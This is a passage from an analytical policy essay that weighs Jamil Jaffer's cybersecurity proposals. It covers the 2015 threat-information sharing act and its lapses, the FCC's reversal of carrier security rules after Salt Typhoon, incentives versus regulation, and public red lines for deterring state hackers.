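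Small operators can't do much of this alone. CSIS expects local power and water utilities to lag because they lack money, expertise and a sense of urgency. Many of them run old industrial equipment that needs custom fixes. Moving office systems to a large cloud provider can protect them better, but the machines that control the pumps have to stay at the plant. Where a utility can't repair a system without interrupting service, the letter recommends protecting it some other way and testing that the protection works. For example, the utility could disconnect the system from the internet, provided someone knows it is connected.

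A small water company benefits from Project Glasswing without doing any work if its suppliers fix their software and the updates install automatically. For everything else, it needs people to come and do the work, and the letter asks governments and AI companies to pay for hands-on help. That help would be closer to the mutual aid utilities give each other after an ice storm than to anything IronDome could send.

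## What does he want government and companies to do?

Jaffer wants the government to share more information, and his main example is Salt Typhoon. CISA saw the hackers in federal networks but mistook their activity for a separate campaign, and no warning reached the phone companies. At the December hearing, Jaffer compared this to the CIA spotting two of the future September 11 hijackers in Kuala Lumpur and not telling the FBI that they had US visas.

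The comparison is only partly right. The CIA knew who the two men were, but CISA didn't know it was looking at Salt Typhoon, so it couldn't have told the phone companies which group to expect. It could still have sent them the technical traces it had, such as the addresses and tools the hackers used, which would have helped if the hackers used the same ones against the phone companies. In this case the government had the information and, by Jaffer's account, didn't pass it on, but the law he most wants Congress to strengthen mainly protects companies when they share information.

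### The 2015 sharing act

Under the 2015 sharing act, a company that discovers, for example, an internet address hackers are using may report it to the government or other companies. Sharing is voluntary, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) explains. If the company follows the act's rules, nobody can sue it for sharing, and exchanging the data with a competitor doesn't break antitrust law. Regulators can't use the data to bring an enforcement action against it. The act also authorizes companies to monitor networks and run defensive measures, according to the law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

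Jaffer wants Congress to make the act permanent and bring back protections proposed in CISPA, an earlier House bill he helped write. (The House passed it in April 2012, though Jaffer's *Statement for the Record* (2025) gives the year as 2011.) The bill would have protected companies that acted in good faith when sharing threat information or making decisions based on it. For example, a bank that received a warning and reasonably but wrongly left a system running would probably have had a defense if customers sued. Jaffer also wants to bring back the bill's provision letting companies share their information with any federal agency.

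Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the House bill. They objected that it overrode existing privacy laws and defined threat information so loosely that companies could hand over customers' messages, including to the National Security Agency, without removing personal details. Customers would have had little recourse if a company shared too much. The Obama White House threatened a veto, partly over privacy. The 2015 act met some of these objections. Companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to a threat, and most of what they send the government goes through the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department.

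Jaffer's two requests would affect privacy differently. Protecting a company's decisions mostly affects who pays when a decision turns out badly. Letting companies go to any agency would reopen a direct route to the intelligence agencies, which was a large part of what critics feared. Congress could protect companies' decisions without reopening that route.

Neither request would have fixed the missed warning, but Jaffer's proposal on classified intelligence comes closer. He wants the government to give more people in industry security clearances and to share secrets in a form that companies can act on. A cleared executive can't do much with a warning if the engineers who run the network aren't allowed to see it. But attackers may also learn from a usable warning how American intelligence found them, especially if thousands of companies suddenly block the same address. Jaffer's argument is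 strongest for technical details that the government can share without revealing how it got them.

The act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress didn't revive it until November 12. It lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). Congress then renewed it retroactively and later extended it again. As of early December 2026, it is in force until December 11. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it through 2035 in the annual defense bill, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

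The main obstacle to a long renewal of the act is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He told Roll Call that he would support one if it included an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The act and the agency share the initials CISA, and the committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused Paul of confusing them.

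The lapses give a rough idea of how much the legal protection matters. One security executive said some organizations stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). But Michael Daniel, who now runs an alliance of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have put off new participants. Computer Weekly also judged that the 2025 lapse had a limited effect on actual sharing. If liability were the main obstacle, six weeks without protection should have reduced sharing more. This is a weak test, because companies could reasonably guess that Congress would renew the act and cover the gap, as it did. Still, claims that sharing depends on the act look overstated, and the lapses give little reason to expect a surge if Congress strengthens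 it.

Daniel also said that CISA has been sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to lower "staffing and dollars". Better legal protection for companies won't produce the warnings Jaffer wants if the agency has fewer people to write them.

### Incentives before rules

Jaffer objects to regulation largely because of how lawyers respond to it. At the December hearing, he said they tell their clients to do "the minimum necessary, at the latest time possible". He thinks directors and chief executives will push for better security themselves if the government instead offers tax benefits or protection from lawsuits. He also doubts that any agency can write detailed rules fast enough to keep up with attackers who use AI.

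Jaffer wants the government to offer tax incentives for better defenses and to treat companies that comply with one agency's rules as complying with similar rules elsewhere. He is stricter about federal suppliers, and told Senator Eric Schmitt that they should have to show an independent auditor that they apply the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidelines for managing security risks. Suppliers that passed could win contracts faster.

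The proposal for compatible rules is easy to support, since describing the same precautions to several regulators in several formats doesn't make a company more secure. The tax proposal is harder to support because Jaffer's own argument about lawyers also applies to it. Somebody has to define which spending qualifies for a tax break, and a company's lawyers can look for the cheapest product that meets the definition, just as they look for the cheapest way to obey a rule. The government would also give some companies tax breaks for work they were going to do anyway.

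Jaffer allows for government intervention in rare and clear cases. The usual case is a market failure, and phone security looks like one. When a carrier leaves a router unpatched, much of the harm falls on customers whose calls the hackers record and on investigators whose wiretaps they discover. The carrier bears only part of that harm, so it has reason to spend too little on security. A subsidy could correct this as well as a rule could, but taxpayers would then pay carriers for basic precautions such as changing default passwords.

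He takes the same approach to AI, consistent with his July 2024 complaint about comparing it to nuclear weapons. In written answers to Senator Ted Cruz after the December hearing, he urged Congress to "occupy the field" with policies that favor innovation, to prevent state and federal rules that would slow AI companies down. He also suggested tax incentives for people who fund or build AI defenses, especially if they agree not to supply America's adversaries, take their money or invest alongside them. Investment firms like Paladin, where he is a venture partner, could presumably benefit from those incentives.

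Paladin also helped launch voluntary commitments by investors on trust, safety and security. Investors have influence over a startup because it may need their money before it has any customers, and they can ask about security while the product is still easy to change. But an investor who insists on costly precautions may lose the deal to one who doesn't, and a pledge by venture investors has little effect on a company that no longer needs venture money.

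The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, is more doubtful than Jaffer about voluntary arrangements for AI. It expects the labs' voluntary sharing with the government to be insufficient as openness becomes more expensive for them, and argues that companies lack the commercial incentives to manage risks to the whole country. Jaffer could answer that this is why he wants to change the incentives. Incentives work for things a company can be paid to do, such as buying better defenses, but they work less well for getting a lab to disclose a danger in its own product, because disclosure might cost the lab far more than any plausible tax break would return.

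Both camps could probably accept a narrower change. Daniel wants Congress to update the 2015 sharing act to cover threats such as distillation attacks, in which somebody copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He thinks the act's existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need to share, but that new ones would help.

### The phone companies as a test case

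The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried both approaches within a year. In January 2025 it ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed making communications companies certify each year that they had and were following an up-to-date plan for managing cyber risks. That November, under a new chairman, the commission voted along party lines to reverse the ruling and withdraw the proposal. It relied instead on the carriers' voluntary promises to tighten their security.

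Jaffer told Cruz he was "strongly supportive" of the change. He thought the January ruling punished victims for what a foreign government had done to them, and that the FCC knew less about cyber threats than other agencies and the industry did. He also objected that the FCC was regulating the carriers without accounting for the government's own missed warning. That is a fair complaint about the government, but the carriers could have failed too, and may still have needed rules.

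Debra Jordan, who ran the FCC's public safety bureau when the commission adopted the ruling, made the best case for binding rules at the same hearing. She pointed out that the November decision set up no process for holding carriers to their promises. FCC investigations had repeatedly found companies that hadn't taken basic steps such as changing default passwords. She wanted every carrier to follow the NIST framework or something similar and to show the government its progress in a secure setting. She wanted carriers punished only for neglecting the basics, not for failing to stop an attack nobody could have predicted.

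That last point counters much of what Jaffer says about blaming victims. The industry replied that rules become checklists. Robert Mayer of USTelecom warned of a system in which 40 to 70 percent of a company's security staff end up doing paperwork. Jordan said the plans weren't checklists, and the FCC already required them from some companies. Senator Luján asked Mayer which of several basic protections, such as patching known flaws and using more than a password to log in, was too burdensome. Mayer said they were "not burdensome".

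Jaffer and Jordan are closer than their positions on the FCC suggest. He wants companies that sell to the government to undergo independent audits against the NIST framework, and she wants carriers to follow the same framework and prove that they do. Jordan also said she would welcome incentives alongside accountability. If it's reasonable to audit a small software supplier, it's hard to see why a national phone company should only have to promise that it complies. Jaffer could still favor incentives while requiring carriers to pass an audit to receive them.

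Nobody can yet say which approach works better. Mayer called the FCC's rules ineffective, but the certification requirement never took effect, and the ruling stood for only ten months. The voluntary approach was twelve days old when Jaffer testified. AT&T and Verizon said they had contained the hackers, but Senator Cantwell told the hearing that both had refused to give her documents showing what they had done. She also quoted the FCC's chairman as saying "We are still being exploited" while he was rolling back the rules. The break-ins came before the carriers' promises, so this doesn't prove that the promises failed, but it does show how hard it is for an outsider to find out whether the carriers are keeping them.

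Jaffer wants Congress and the executive branch to appoint an independent commission on Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, modeled on the 9/11 Commission. Legislators would serve on it with private-sector and policy experts, which should give its proposals a better chance of becoming law. The commission might help, but it would need the power to demand documents, given what happened to Cantwell's request, and it would need to examine CISA as closely as the carriers, because each has a reason to blame the other.

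### Making attackers pay

Jaffer thinks the United States could deter cyberattacks by convincing attackers that they would face unacceptable consequences, but that it hasn't seriously tried. In his view, foreign governments don't know which attacks would provoke a response or what the response would be. When Washington does retaliate, it often does so quietly, so other governments learn nothing from it. He wants the United States to announce its red lines, be open about its capabilities, and act quickly and visibly when someone crosses a line. He would treat an attack on American communications infrastructure as an attack on the country.

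He also argues that silence is dangerous. He testified in 2023 that an adversary that gets away with one attack will try something bolder, and may eventually cross a line that neither side knew existed, forcing the United States into a major response. This seems to me his best argument for red lines, because it holds even if they prevent only some attacks. Experts at a House hearing in January 2026 also largely favored a more offensive approach to foreign hackers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Experts press for large‑scale US offensive cyber operations at House hearing* (2026).

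To retaliate, though, the government has to know who attacked. It eventually identified three Chinese companies in the Salt Typhoon case and sanctioned one. But a quick response might have to rest on an early judgment like the one CISA got wrong. Jaffer agreed with Senator Todd Young that when a ship cuts an undersea cable, those responsible should have to show that it was an accident. That could work for ships, which have owners and leave a visible track. It would be harder to apply to hackers, who often work through other people's computers and routers, because the owners of those devices can't explain what the hackers were doing.

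A public red line also commits the country that draws it. If China crossed one, the president would have to retaliate or show every other government that the line meant nothing. Retaliation is riskier when China may already have hidden access to American power and water systems that it could use in reply. Attackers can also learn from a precise line how much they can do safely. Jaffer would presumably say that the present drift is riskier still, and he may be right, but his argument depends on the United States being able to withstand the next move. He concedes that Iran and North Korea are much harder to deter than China and Russia.

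Espionage is the hardest case because the United States does so much of it. In May 2026 Jaffer testified to the House Intelligence Committee about Section 702, a surveillance law that lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies. He called it "literally the most important intelligence collection authority, bar none", according to Legis1 (2026). A government that values this kind of spying so highly can't credibly treat it as an act of war when China does it. It can impose sanctions or bring criminal charges, but a foreign intelligence service may think the president's phone calls are worth the consequences.

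Red lines therefore make most sense for disruption. They might also work for pre-positioning, since a state that hides in a small town's water system is unlikely to be there to collect intelligence. They would probably help least against Salt Typhoon, the case Jaffer spends the most time on.

Red lines also depend on a government that is willing to enforce them. In his answers to Cruz, Jaffer praised the Trump administration's readiness to push back against adversaries and hoped its coming cyber strategy would do the same. He was less hopeful about China in his May testimony, as Legis1 reports it. The testimony was mostly about surveillance law and the intelligence agencies, but he also said the administration hadn't effectively rebuilt an earlier counterintelligence effort, "in part because we're trying to do deals with China", and called that a mistake. Punishing China also hurts the United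 States, and announcing a red line doesn't make a president more willing to accept that harm.
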